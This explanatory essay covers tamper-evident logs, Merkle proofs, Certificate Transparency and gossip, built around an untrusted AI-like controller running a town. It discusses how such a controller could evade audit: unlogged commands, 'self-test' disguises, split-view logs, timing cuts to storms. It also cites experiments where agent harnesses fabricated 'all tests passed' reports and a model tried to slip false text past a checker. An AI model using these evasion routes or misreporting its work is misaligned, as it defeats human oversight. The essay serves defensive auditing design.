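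A log must never sign two inconsistent checkpoints, meaning two that no consistency proof can connect. The mathematics does not prevent the controller from signing two such checkpoints, perhaps to show them to different people, and Laurie and colleagues leave the remedies for this outside their standard. But two signed checkpoints for size 8 with different roots prove misconduct by themselves. If the sizes differ, as with R6 and R8′, C can take the eight entries behind R8′, compute the root of the first six, and show that it differs from R6.

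Checkpoints also help to establish when things happened. An entry must have existed by the time an outsider first received a checkpoint that covers it, whatever date the entry gives. Mih uses this to limit backdating. The town could keep its register of requests in a Merkle tree as well. Suppose the controller cut B's power at 10:00 and cited a request. If no register checkpoint that outsiders held by then covered the request, the controller would have no independent evidence that the request came first. A checkpoint that an outsider received at 9:30 would let an honest controller prove that a request it covers existed before the cut.

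### The cost of a simpler structure

A hash chain protects the same history with less machinery. Each link is the hash of the previous link joined to the next entry:

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ entry i)

The newest link, or head, depends on every entry so far. If the controller edited entry 5, links 5, 6 and 7 would all change, and anyone who had kept an old copy of one of them could detect the edit by recomputing the chain.

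Proving an old entry with the chain can take a lot of recomputing. If household C holds link 7 and wants proof of entry 5, it needs link 4 and entries 5, 6 and 7. For a log this small, that is about as much as a Merkle proof requires. But the household can't skip entries in the chain, so the proof grows with the number of entries added after entry 5.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, compared a hash chain with a tree for a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes, with the hash chain and about 3 kilobytes with the tree. If the town had 4,000 households and the controller acted 55 times a day in each, its log would reach 80 million entries in a year. With a hash chain, household B would have to download hundreds of megabytes to confirm that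 the log contains one power cut from the middle of that year.

Extending a chain takes less computation, since each new entry requires only one more hash. Crosby and Wallach consider this a fleeting advantage. A log is useful only if somebody audits it, and auditing a chain means working through every entry since the last check. Chains therefore suit logs with few entries, or logs whose readers all download everything. Speed is unlikely to be a problem for the town's tree, which would need to add fewer than three events per second. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 per second on a single processor core.

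Chains and trees have the same weakness at the end of the log. If the controller deletes entries 5, 6 and 7 and presents link 4 as the head, the shortened chain is still valid. The controller could also rewrite entry 5 and recompute the later links to produce another valid chain. Only someone who holds a later head from the original chain can detect either change. With a Merkle tree, someone must still have kept a root that covers the original entries. *Right to History* concedes that a person with full control of the computer could stop its logging program, change the stored records and rebuild the tree. It proposes special hardware and copies of the root kept elsewhere as defenses. The tree's advantage is that outsiders need little work to check a huge log against the few checkpoints they have kept.

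### Logging without trusting the logger

Certificate logs use essentially the tree that Crosby and Wallach proposed, but they handle trees that are not full differently. Many earlier designs protected data from a dishonest storage provider but trusted the author who signed it, whereas Crosby and Wallach assumed that the author was dishonest too. In their model, clients send events to an untrusted logger, which signs a new commitment (the equivalent of a checkpoint) after every event. Auditors then demand proofs that old events are still there and that successive commitments agree.

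They want to guarantee that a consistency check will expose tampering, because they consider it impractical to prevent when the logger holds the records. This works only if someone runs the check. If a logger knows that nobody will ever audit a particular commitment, it can change the events behind that commitment without being caught. Clients must therefore pass each commitment to auditors as soon as they receive it, and at least one auditor must be honest. Not every auditor has to check every commitment, because a logger that tampers regularly soon has only a tiny chance of escaping random checks.

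Crosby and Wallach assume that clients follow the rules when they submit an event, even if those clients later conspire with the logger. That assumption does not hold in the town, where the client is the controller, the party under suspicion.

Crosby and Wallach also made the tree searchable, using a method they call Merkle aggregation. The client marks certain entries, and a node carries the mark if anything below it does. The hashes cover the marks, so the logger cannot remove one later without failing an audit. The town could use this to mark every entry that cites no request. Entry 5 would have the mark, and so would N45, N47 and the root. A reader who asked for all marked entries would receive entry 5 and three hashes shown as unmarked: L4, N67 and N03. Those three cover the rest of the log, so the reader would know that the list was complete. The marks would be public, so everyone would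 learn that an action without a request had occurred, but not in which household.

The reader would still depend on the controller to mark its entries truthfully. If the controller falsely marked entry 5 as having a request, the search would miss it, and B would discover the lie only by opening the entry and reading the word "none".

### What cryptographers have proved

Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, turned the informal claims about these logs into four precise properties and proved that Certificate Transparency has them. Three of the properties concern a dishonest logger:

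- It cannot present two different lists of entries that both match one checkpoint.
- It cannot present a list that matches a checkpoint together with a valid inclusion proof, under the same checkpoint, for an entry that is missing from the list.
- It cannot connect two checkpoints with a valid consistency proof unless the earlier list is the beginning of the later one.

The fourth protects an honest logger from a dishonest monitor. Before adding a certificate, a certificate log returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed period. Dowling and colleagues proved that a monitor cannot frame a log that has kept this promise. The town needs this protection too, because a log that anyone could discredit with false accusations would be of little use against the controller.

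"Cannot" here means that any successful cheat would also have to break the underlying cryptography. For example, a controller that violated the first property might produce two versions of the eight-entry list that differ only in entry 5 but have the same root. We can find a collision by comparing the two trees from the top down. If the pairs of hashes just below the root differ, then two different inputs have given the same root, which is a collision. If the pairs match, we make the same comparison at N47, then N45, and finally L5. If we reach L5 without finding a collision, the two versions of entry 5 are different texts with the same leaf hash, which is a collision. Any method for cheating the log can therefore be used to find collisions with only a modest amount of extra computing. The arguments for the other two properties of this kind trace a similar path through the tree.

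Dowling and colleagues treat entries as arbitrary strings of data, so their results apply to logs of power cuts as well as logs of certificates. Their results also cover a logger that makes up its own roots. Earlier proofs by Crosby assumed that every root came from a genuine list, which is unsafe to assume when a controller runs its own log.

All four proofs assume a hash function for which nobody can find collisions, and the fourth also assumes signatures that nobody can forge. Dowling and colleagues also assume that monitors eventually share all the checkpoints they have seen. Their proofs don't cover failures to act, because cryptography can't force a log to include an entry or a monitor to warn a victim. But if a log breaks a signed promise to include an entry, the promise and a later checkpoint without that entry are evidence against the log.

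### A controller that is good at cryptanalysis

The assumption about collisions deserves more scrutiny in the town than on the web. A controller able to run everyone's affairs might be much better at breaking codes than any attacker so far. Because it also writes its own entries, it could prepare two versions of entry 5 with the same hash in advance, log one, and swap in the other when B complained. This is easier than matching the hash of an entry that someone else had written. Dowling and colleagues point out that some signature schemes built from hashes do not depend on collision resistance, but that the trees in certificate logs do.

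Researchers have so far found collisions only for shortened versions of SHA-256, which processes data in 64 steps. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reports a collision that took just 1.2 hours of computing, and by 2026 the practical record had reached 35 steps.

AI systems have begun to help develop such attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this attack. The model also improved attacks on SHA-1, an older hash function, though by less than a factor of ten. None of the results affected a system in use.

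In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) doubts that this will lead to a general collapse. He welcomes the work but observes that the model's attack on the widely used cipher AES covers only 7 of its 10 rounds. He suggests that the model's failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result. Symmetric cryptography includes hash functions as well as ciphers like AES, so this is mildly reassuring for the log. But the evidence is about the models of 2026, and the town's controller would be more capable. As a precaution, the town could hash every entry and node with two unrelated functions, so that the controller would need a collision in both at once.

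Broken signatures would do less damage than broken hashes. The three properties that restrain a dishonest logger do not depend on signatures, so forging signatures would not help the controller hide an edited entry from household C. But C would have more trouble convincing others, because the controller could claim that somebody had forged the old checkpoint.

As long as the hash function holds, the controller cannot change or remove any of entries 0 to 5 without failing a check that any holder of the size-6 checkpoint can run. This guarantee covers only what the controller wrote down. If those entries are false, the log is at best what Mih calls "a perfectly witnessed set of false records". A log also cannot prove that its keeper entered everything. If the controller had cut the power to household D without making an entry, every inclusion and consistency proof in the town would still be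 valid.

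## Interventions that never reach the log

A log that omits the power cut at household D still has integrity, because nobody altered an entry, but it is incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* takes this distinction from a financial auditing standard, which covers both whether the recorded events happened and whether the books include every event. An auditor can check the first by picking entries and looking for the events behind them. To check the second, the auditor has to start from outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and trace them into the books.

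### Why a valid log cannot clear the controller

Corollary 3 of the same paper shows that cryptography applied to the controller's own entries cannot settle the second question. The proof assumes that the party under audit writes and signs its own records, and that it may leave out an action but never records one it did not take. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them.

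Suppose the claim is that the controller made no uninvited intervention at household D in March. The controller may have left D alone, or it may have cut D's power and logged nothing. The log entries, their signatures and the checkpoints held by outsiders are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only these records must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the controller had cut the power, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it had left D alone, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

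The corollary holds wherever a violation could leave every independent record unchanged. A stronger hash function would not help, because the controller has not broken the existing one. Detecting the violation requires a record that the controller does not write and that would have looked different if the controller had cut the power. The paper proves only that such evidence is necessary, and notes that it is not sufficient without further measures, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

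### An experiment with 28 false records

The paper cites an experiment that shows the same problem in working software. An AI coding agent runs inside a harness, a program that passes messages between the AI model and its tools and writes the record of the run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified a harness called aider so that it falsified the records of 28 runs. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In the other 14, it ended the record with a paragraph the model had not produced, stating that every test had passed.

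A hash chain over the harness's own record verified on all 28 runs, which was correct because nobody changed the record after the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness. One part of it logged every request to the model and every reply, and another logged each process that started and each file that changed. A program compared the ledger with the record, counting anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the record as a fabrication. It found all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications, and it raised no alarm on 28 ordinary aider records.

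The model behind Corollary 3 rules out invented actions, so only the omissions illustrate the corollary. The test was also easy, because the experimenters knew what was false. In the first version, the harness could have written to the ledger, although it did not. Dai and colleagues then isolated the harness and repeated the runs, and the counts stayed the same.

A later, harder test covered 84 runs of three harnesses, with the comparison rules fixed in advance and all network traffic forced through the recorder. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and reported no fabrication in the 84 unaltered records.

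It also found omissions that nobody had planted. An unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left 37 of 412 tool calls out of its records. When a model sends several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection, so the record looks orderly. A missing entry in the town's log could likewise result from a bug, so it would not prove that the controller had tried to hide something.

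Reading the record more carefully doesn't reliably reveal omissions. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether each aider record was faithful. One model rejected 7 of the 14 records with an omission and 5 of 13 honest ones, while the other rejected 8 of the 14 with an omission and 11 of 14 honest ones.

### A breaker that demands proof

The most direct remedy is to make unlogged commands useless. Household D's breaker would refuse to cut the power unless the command came with an inclusion proof. This would work as follows:

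1. The controller writes the entry and signs a checkpoint that covers it.
2. It sends the breaker the command, the entry with its opening, the inclusion proof and the checkpoint.
3. The breaker checks that the entry describes this exact command, then computes the root from the proof and compares it with the checkpoint.
4. The breaker checks that the new checkpoint extends the last one it accepted, and only then cuts the power.

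The breaker would also need evidence that the rest of the town has the same checkpoint, since the controller could make one for D's breaker alone.

Browsers require only a log's promise to include a certificate, without checking that the log has included it. Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends a draft to a log, which returns a signed promise called a signed certificate timestamp. The authority puts the promise into the finished certificate, where the browser checks it. Chrome gives the log at most 24 hours to keep the promise. Engineers accepted this compromise to avoid delay. If certificates had to wait for inclusion and a log signed one root a day, a website would wait 12 hours on average for a certificate that authorities now issue in seconds.

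In *A hard look at Certificate Transparency*, a 2023 post on the blog Educated Guesswork, Eric Rescorla argues that the compromise reduces the scheme to trusting the logs. A dishonest authority could collude with logs that sign a promise to add a certificate and never add it. Browsers would accept the certificate, and the owner of the domain name could not find it. Under Chrome's rules at the time, the authority would have needed two such logs, or three for certificates valid for more than 180 days. Rescorla concludes that the promise is just a second signature, which would not need a Merkle tree. He still considers the system very useful, partly because many problems at certificate authorities are mistakes that nobody is trying to hide.

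Emily Stark, who works on Chrome, replied that the browser does check some promises afterward. For a small share of connections, Chrome by default asks Google whether it has a record of the promise, using a lookup designed to protect the user's privacy. If Google should have a record but doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate. Ryan Hurst, formerly of Google, argued that this auditing lets Chrome verify inclusion, and that Chrome vets logs more to keep the ecosystem healthy than because it needs to trust them.

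Rescorla revised his post and acknowledged that the audits would eventually expose an unlogged certificate if the attacker used it often enough. But by then a browser would already have accepted it, and a powerful attacker might block the victim's report. The check also depends on Google having seen every certificate.

For the town, Rescorla's side of the argument is much stronger. On the web, different organizations usually run the log and the certificate authority, so a promise from the log's operator adds some evidence. The town's controller keeps its own log, so a promise to log an intervention would add no evidence beyond the controller's own word. An audit the next day would also come too late for someone who needed the power that night.

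Software can check the proof itself, as the Go programming language's tool does. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* describes Go's checksum database, a transparency log of hashes for published software packages. Before the Go tool accepts a package that is new to a project, it normally checks an inclusion proof for the hash and confirms that the log has only grown since the last check. The database logs a package version when somebody first asks for it, so that user may have to wait a little.

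A browser that asks a log for a proof reveals which site its user is visiting. D's breaker would not have this privacy problem, because checking a command that the controller sent would reveal nothing.

### Certificates with the proof built in

Engineers are now redesigning web certificates to include the proof. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order, in which an authority signs a certificate and then submits it to a log. Instead, the authority keeps a log of everything it issues and certifies something by adding it to that log. It signs a checkpoint and sends the new state of the log to outside cosigners, who check that the log has only grown. The finished certificate combines the certified information, an inclusion proof and the signatures. This is closer to the town's arrangement than today's certificate logs are, because the party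 under scrutiny keeps its own log.

The main reason for the redesign is that signatures that resist quantum computers are large. One common type takes 2,420 bytes. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a later draft from the internet standards body, gives an example in which an authority signs a checkpoint every two seconds. Each batch contains about 2,500 certificates, and an inclusion proof needs 12 hashes, or 384 bytes, plus the signatures. Browsers that receive trusted hashes in advance don't need the signatures. If those hashes are updated hourly, the proof takes 736 bytes.

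A checkpoint every two seconds would also work for the town, where each would cover about five interventions. Household A would hardly notice the delay when unlocking a door, but it would be too long for a pacemaker.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) states that under this design nobody can issue a certificate without including it in a public tree. The IETF draft qualifies this claim, because a dishonest authority could put an entry's hash in the tree and refuse to show anyone the entry. Every proof would pass, but the domain's owner could not read what the authority had certified. Browsers can guard against this by requiring a signature from a cosigner that keeps a full copy of the log, or by rejecting the numbers of the missing entries. The town's breakers avoid this problem by requiring the opening with each command.

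The new certificates have had little use so far. Google and Cloudflare have tested them on real traffic, backing each one with a conventional certificate in case something fails. Google plans to start public use in early 2027, and Help Net Security's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026) reports that Cloudflare intends to begin regular issuance in the same quarter.

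Even a strict breaker controls only its own circuit. If the controller can switch off the transformer that serves D's street, it can black out the house without sending D's breaker a command. Every switch between the power station and the house would need the same check. And if the controller writes the breaker's software, it can include a secret command that skips the check. To prevent that, someone other than the controller would have to build, install and update the breakers, which may be hard to insist on if the controller makes better ones.

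### Numbering the commands

A recorder between the controller and the breakers could reveal an omission even if it could not block commands. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose recorders at five points that an AI agent must pass through to act, such as tool calls and messages to other agents. Each recorder numbers the events on its channel consecutively, links its records in a hash chain and publishes summary hashes to a transparency log. If the records for household D's line jump from command 17 to 19, a reader knows that 18 is missing as soon as 19 appears.

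The gap does not show what command 18 did, and it appears only when the next command arrives, which might take weeks on a quiet line. *Agent Authenticator* adds a signed heartbeat, a regular message showing that the recorder is still running. If each heartbeat also gave the latest command number, D could discover that a command was missing without waiting for the next one.

*Agent Authenticator* also includes an increasing counter and the newest hash in the recorder's chain with every call it signs, so each service that receives a call gets a fingerprint of all earlier records. In the town, the next command to household A's door lock would carry a hash that covers the power cut at D. If someone later removed the power cut from the records, the hash sent to A's lock would be evidence of the change.

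All of this works only if the recorder, not the controller, assigns the numbers. A controller that numbered its own commands could leave the power cut unnumbered and give 18 to the next command. The recorder might also be dishonest. Sardianos and colleagues concede that their design cannot defeat a colluding recorder within one organization. It can only expose inconsistencies between recorders that belong to different organizations. For example, the electricity company could keep one recorder at the substation, and household D could keep another at the house.

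Commands sent over a second wire without a recorder would leave no gap in the numbering, so the numbering could not reveal them. Sardianos and colleagues propose that, before the system starts, operators publish a signed list of the channels that have recorders and the known channels that don't. Investigators could then tell lost records from records that nobody had arranged to keep. The list cannot include a channel that only the controller knows about.

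If the controller designed the breaker, it could cut the power without a second wire. It could send a command labeled "self-test" that the breaker treated as "power off", and the recorder would number a command that looked harmless. Dai and colleagues tested a similar deception, in which the harness changed a failed test into a passed one before the model or the record received the result, so the ledger of model traffic contained the false result too. Their separate log of processes had captured the code each test returned when it finished, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The town should therefore record whether current is flowing as well as what the controller commanded.

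Neither *HANSARD* nor *Agent Authenticator* exists as a complete system, so no one has measured how often such recorders would miss something or raise false alarms.

### Records signed by secure hardware

A recorder is only useful if the controller cannot alter its program or steal its signing key. Secure hardware can help with both. A chip can hold a key that software cannot copy, and it can sign a hash of the running program. An outsider who knows the approved program's hash can then check that the recorder is running that program, a process called remote attestation.

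*Agent Authenticator* grades protection at four levels. At the lowest, ordinary software holds the key. The next relies on the operating system's key store or a cloud provider's identity service. The third uses a dedicated chip for the key but leaves the rest of the computer exposed. At the highest, the hardware also isolates the agent's code and measures the program that runs it. At regular intervals, the design replaces the key that signs its records, in a way meant to prevent someone who steals the current key from forging older records.

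However, attestation shows which program made the record, not whether the record is complete. If the controller cuts D's power over a line the recorder does not monitor, the chip will sign a record that omits the power cut, and the signature will still be valid.

Most desktop operating systems cannot attest which program asked the signing chip for a signature, and an administrator can bypass the software that tries to check. *Agent Authenticator* excludes physical attacks on the chip and attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine from its security analysis, and it assumes the hardware makers are trustworthy. A controller that maintained the town's breakers would probably have administrator rights and physical access, and it might also design the chips. Attestation would be much more effective against a controller that could reach the breakers only through the network.

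### Comparing the log with what households observe

Household D's lights went out, which gives it some evidence that does not come from any recorder and, unlike the other remedies, does not depend on which wire the controller used. D could plug in a battery-powered meter that records when the power fails and compare its readings with the log. An outage missing from the log suggests an unlogged intervention, and a logged power cut that the meter did not record may be a false entry.

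The cause of the outage is harder to establish. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a similar case in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account, so the verdict on that email is undecidable. D's outage is just as ambiguous, but the controller would be a much more likely cause if the neighbors still had power and the breaker's own record showed that it had opened on command. A controller could avoid suspicion by waiting to cut the power until a storm, when an outage would look natural.

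Comparisons like this can also produce many false alarms at first. Dai and colleagues compared 115 unaltered records with the ledger, allowing only the exceptions they had specified in advance, and wrongly flagged 37. Most were flagged because the harness had never sent the last tool's output back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic had no copy. The town would have to learn which mismatches are normal before it accused the controller.

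The comparison must also count events, not just look for matches. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model their rules and asked it to slip false text past the check. It never succeeded with newly written text, but all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence passed, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained that sentence. The experimenters then allowed each item in the ledger to match only once, and the model failed in all 50 attempts of the next round. In the town, if the controller unlocked A's door twice but logged it once, both unlockings could match the same entry unless the comparison also limited each entry to one match.

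Households will notice a dark room or an open door, but probably not a medical pump that delivers 5% less than it should. If the controller designed the pump, both the display and the log could falsely show the full dose. To discover the shortfall, the household would need a measurement that does not rely on the controller's equipment, such as a nurse weighing the fluid bag before and after the infusion.

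## Showing different logs to different people, and gossip as a remedy

A breaker that requires an inclusion proof forces the controller to log each power cut. However, the controller could show one version of the log to the breaker and another to everyone else. Engineers call this equivocation, and they call the resulting incompatible versions a split view.

### One power cut, two logs

Suppose the town's log has five entries, and everyone holds the same checkpoint for them, with the root R5. The controller then writes two versions of entry 5:

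| | Log shown to B's breaker | Log shown to household B and the rest of the town |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 0 to 4 | Identical | Identical |
| Entry 5 | Power cut at household B, no request | Heating turned up at household C, as C requested |
| Signed checkpoint | Size 6, root R6 | Size 6, root R6′ |

The breaker receives R6, an inclusion proof for the power cut, and a consistency proof from R5 to R6. All three pass its checks, so it cuts the power. Household B downloads all six entries of the other log, computes R6′, and confirms that this log also extends R5. It finds no new entry with its own tag. Every signature and proof on both sides is valid. The proofs by Dowling and colleagues do not rule this out, because they assume that monitors share their checkpoints.

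Anyone who obtains both checkpoints can prove the deception, because they have different roots for the same log size. B could take them to a neighbor, a newspaper or a court, and each could check the controller's signatures without trusting B or knowing anything about its electricity.

Each checkpoint looks valid on its own, though, and R6 contains no sign that R6′ exists. The simplest place to compare them is B's own house, where the breaker already has to send B the opening of each entry and could send the checkpoint too. This works only if the controller cannot interfere with what the breaker sends.

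### Why the two logs can never rejoin

*Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) studied the same problem in shared file storage a decade before certificate logs existed. It defined fork consistency. Under fork consistency, if a dishonest server hides even one user's change from another user, those two users will never again see each other's changes.

Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, explain this with a simplified version of their file system. Each user signs every operation together with the full history before it, and rejects any history that lacks their own last operation. Suppose Ann changes a file and the server hides the change from Ben, who then signs a history without it. If the server later shows Ben anything new from Ann, her signature will also cover the hidden change, and Ben will discover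 the deception. To avoid detection, the server has to keep their histories separate from then on.

Consistency proofs have the same effect in the town. B's breaker has accepted R6 and will accept only logs that extend it, while household B will accept only logs that extend R6′. One log could extend both only if the controller found a hash collision. When household B asks for its heating to come on next week, the controller must enter the request in both logs and send each party the matching proof. To hide one power cut, the controller must keep both logs running permanently, and sending one checkpoint to the wrong party could expose it years later.

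Li and colleagues call fork consistency the strongest integrity guarantee possible without a trusted party online. With such a party, users can limit how long a split goes unnoticed. A trusted "time stamp box" could update one file every five seconds, and users who saw its latest update would know that the server had separated them for at most five seconds. Witnesses who cosign checkpoints play a similar role for logs.

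### Gossip through websites

The designers of Certificate Transparency expected browsers to find split views through gossip, the exchange of checkpoints, but left the method for later. In 2015, Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, proposed a method that uses ordinary visits to websites. Their simpler protocol works as follows:

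1. A browser keeps the largest checkpoint it has seen and sends it along with its request to a website.
2. The website's server replies with the largest checkpoint that it has seen.
3. Both sides compare the two. If the sizes match but the roots differ, they have proof of a split view and send it to a monitor and to everyone they gossip with.
4. If the sizes differ, each side asks the log for a consistency proof. If the proof is valid, both keep only the larger checkpoint.
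5. If the log sends a bad proof or repeatedly fails to answer, they send out a warning, which others must check for themselves.

Discarding the smaller checkpoint loses nothing, because any log that contradicts it will also contradict the larger one. Servers carry checkpoints between browsers that never contact each other. In the town, B's breaker might send R6 to the electricity company with a meter reading. When household B pays its bill on the company's website, its phone would receive R6 and detect that it conflicts with R6′.

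The evidence is weaker if the two checkpoints have different sizes. The log cannot produce a valid consistency proof, but a missing answer could also be due to a network fault. Chuat and colleagues therefore treat this case as an alarm rather than proof. A monitor could determine whether the checkpoints conflict by recomputing the smaller checkpoint's root from the log's entries, which browsers and breakers do not store.

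In a second protocol, each message contains two checkpoints and the consistency proof that connects them, so the recipient seldom has to contact the log. Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of both protocols with web traffic from 112 countries. They assumed that one in a thousand internet users, about 2.5 million people, took part and that the log signed a checkpoint every two hours. The simpler protocol added log requests equal to 8.58% of the participants' secure connections, and the second added 0.0058%.

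The simulation measured how well recent checkpoints spread, not how often gossip caught an attack. About 74% of participants held a checkpoint from the past day under the simpler protocol, and 70% did under the second. Without gossip, the share was below 22% when browsers contacted the log only for certificates they had not seen before. Browsers that contacted the log at every connection did about as well as those that gossiped, but they made 7 million requests for the latest checkpoint every two hours instead of about 10,000. They would also have had no defense against a log that sent each of them a different version.

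Even when google.com was the only website taking part, 67% of participants had a recent checkpoint under the simpler protocol. One busy place to exchange checkpoints may therefore be enough to spread them widely. It would also be an obvious target for a controller trying to stop people from discovering that they had been shown different logs.

### Collecting checkpoints inside the network

*Aggregation-Based Gossip for Certificate Transparency* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) proposed moving gossip from browsers to the network. A router or similar device copies the unencrypted checkpoints that pass through it and sends them to a separate program, the challenger, which periodically requests proof from the log that they are all consistent. The challenger sends these requests after a delay and through an anonymity network such as Tor, so that the log cannot trace them to a particular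 router.

The design depends on this secrecy because an attacker who knew which routers were copying checkpoints could send false ones by another route. Dahlberg and colleagues require that nobody be able to tell from outside whether a router is collecting checkpoints. A busy router can avoid slowing down noticeably by copying only a random share of them. The team's prototypes kept up with full network speed.

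To estimate how many people this would protect, they used 20 days of measurements from 4,606 probes worldwide, in networks covering about 40% of IPv4 addresses. In their simulation, installing collectors at a few well-connected networks or exchange points protected a significant portion of internet users. This result is an estimate of coverage and, like Chuat and colleagues' figures, is not a detection rate.

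The design works only if browsers fetch checkpoints in a form that routers can read. Dahlberg and colleagues built it around a plan for Chrome to do this through the internet's address lookup system. According to Educated Guesswork, Chrome seems to have dropped the plan. The town could require unencrypted checkpoints, since they contain nothing secret, but someone other than the controller would have to run the routers.

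### Why browsers never gossiped

On Educated Guesswork, Rescorla points out that browsers have no obvious way to find and talk to each other. The IETF worked on a document with some ideas for gossip but abandoned it after it became complicated. As far as Rescorla knows, no browser ever implemented gossip. Apple's iMessage does use gossip to check a log of encryption keys, which is much easier because its users' devices already exchange messages.

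Browser makers also had to consider privacy. A checkpoint that everyone holds reveals nothing about its holder, but if only a few websites provide a particular old checkpoint, a browser that queries the log about it reveals which sites it may have visited. If a log fails to include a certificate as promised, the browser has to report that certificate, which identifies the site. Chuat and colleagues suggest asking the user's permission first.

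Gossip also cannot help a victim whose whole connection is controlled by the attacker, who can show them a false log and block every message that would contradict it. Dahlberg and colleagues think no gossip scheme that detects split views after the fact can deal with this attack.

Browser makers could instead send out the checkpoints themselves. Rescorla considers this arguably less secure than gossip, since the maker could lie, but the maker already controls the browser's software. For the town, this would be reasonable if a company independent of the controller supplied the breakers and their software, but useless if the controller supplied them.

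### Gossip among monitors

Monitors can gossip more easily than browsers because there are few of them and they have no browsing history to protect. *CTng*, a design by Kong, James and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, combines gossip among monitors with a threshold signature. A group can produce such a signature only if a set number of its members contribute. Browsers then need to check only one signature and contact only one monitor.

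Kong and colleagues allow the attacker to control every certificate authority, every browser except the one being protected, and any number of logs, although the system needs at least one honest log to keep working. The attacker may also control up to *f* of the monitors, of which there must be at least 2*f* + 1. Clocks must roughly agree, and messages between honest parties must arrive within a known time. Each browser must be able to reach at least one honest monitor.

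Time is divided into numbered periods, and each log builds a new tree for each period. The monitors then do the following for each log:

1. The log sends every monitor its checkpoint for the period and all the new entries.
2. Each monitor forwards the first valid checkpoint it receives to the other monitors.
3. It then waits long enough for any conflicting checkpoint to reach it.
4. If no conflict appears and the entries match the root, the monitor contributes its share of the signature. Once *f* + 1 monitors have done so, the signature is complete.
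5. If two checkpoints conflict, or if *f* + 1 monitors report that the checkpoint or entries never arrived, the monitors jointly sign a proof of misbehavior.

At most *f* monitors are dishonest, so every complete signature includes a share from an honest monitor. If two honest monitors had received different checkpoints, each would have forwarded its own during the wait, and neither would have signed. The period numbers also solve the problem of different sizes, because a log may sign only one checkpoint per period, so two different checkpoints for the same period are proof of misconduct.

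A browser downloads the results once per period. They should include either a signed checkpoint or a proof of misbehavior for every log the browser trusts. A monitor gains little by leaving out a log, because the browser then tries another monitor.

Kong and colleagues ran tests with 32 monitors, 8 logs and 400,000 certificates an hour, slightly more than the rate for the whole web in late 2024. The monitors took about 33 seconds to agree when up to 3 of them could be dishonest, and 67 seconds when up to 8 could be. Splitting the logs' data into redundant pieces, so that each monitor had to download less, cut the 67 seconds to 35. With up to 3 dishonest monitors, tripling the number of certificates raised the time from 33 seconds to 77. The tests used artificial data on virtual machines in a testbed, and Kong and colleagues leave a complete formal security proof for later work.

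The town's log would grow about 40 times more slowly than the one in these tests, so its monitors might agree sooner. They would still have to wait in case a conflicting checkpoint was still in transit.

That wait protects the town only if messages arrive on time. With 32 monitors and *f* = 3, four signature shares are enough to sign a checkpoint. If the controller could split the network in half for a few minutes, each half could sign a different checkpoint, even if all 32 monitors were honest. They would discover the conflict once the connection returned, but by then B's breaker might have cut the power. Requiring 18 shares would prevent this, because any two groups of 18 have at least four monitors in common, and at most three of those could be dishonest. But the controller could then stop all signing by cutting off 15 monitors.

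### Split views that have actually occurred

Gossip never became common, but monitors that compare checkpoints have still found several split views. Andrew Ayer runs one of these monitors, Cert Spotter. In 2025, Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 failures since 2016:

| Failure | Number | Did it end the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promise to include a certificate | 6 | Yes |
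| Certificates included too late | 5 | No |
| Outage of several days | 5 | In 3 cases |
| Inconsistent checkpoints | 4 | Yes |
| Lost data | 1 | Yes |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | Yes |
| Compromised private key | 1 | Yes |

Ayer blames six of the failures, and probably four more, on logs that accept a certificate first and add it to the tree later. Such logs can fall behind or lose certificates, which caused five of the six broken promises. He attributes another six failures to unsuitable databases. The remaining causes were two configuration mistakes, two random bit flips (which he lists as cosmic rays), one manual administration error, one operator with too few resources and one security breach. Ayer recommends that a log store a new signed checkpoint before it issues any promise. The town's breakers would enforce this, because they accept only proof of inclusion.

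One of the inconsistent checkpoints came from a log run by the security company Venafi. On February 28, 2017, Amazon's storage service failed shortly after Venafi had backed up its log at 17:36 GMT. The log kept growing, and at 18:42 it signed a checkpoint for 90,167 entries. Its machine shut down soon afterward, and at 22:22 a replacement loaded the outdated backup and signed a checkpoint for 90,161 entries. Some certificates were now in different positions, including one that was at position 90,160 in the original log and 90,157 in the restored one. Venafi noticed within about two minutes and stopped the machine, but nine monitors had already received the bad checkpoint.

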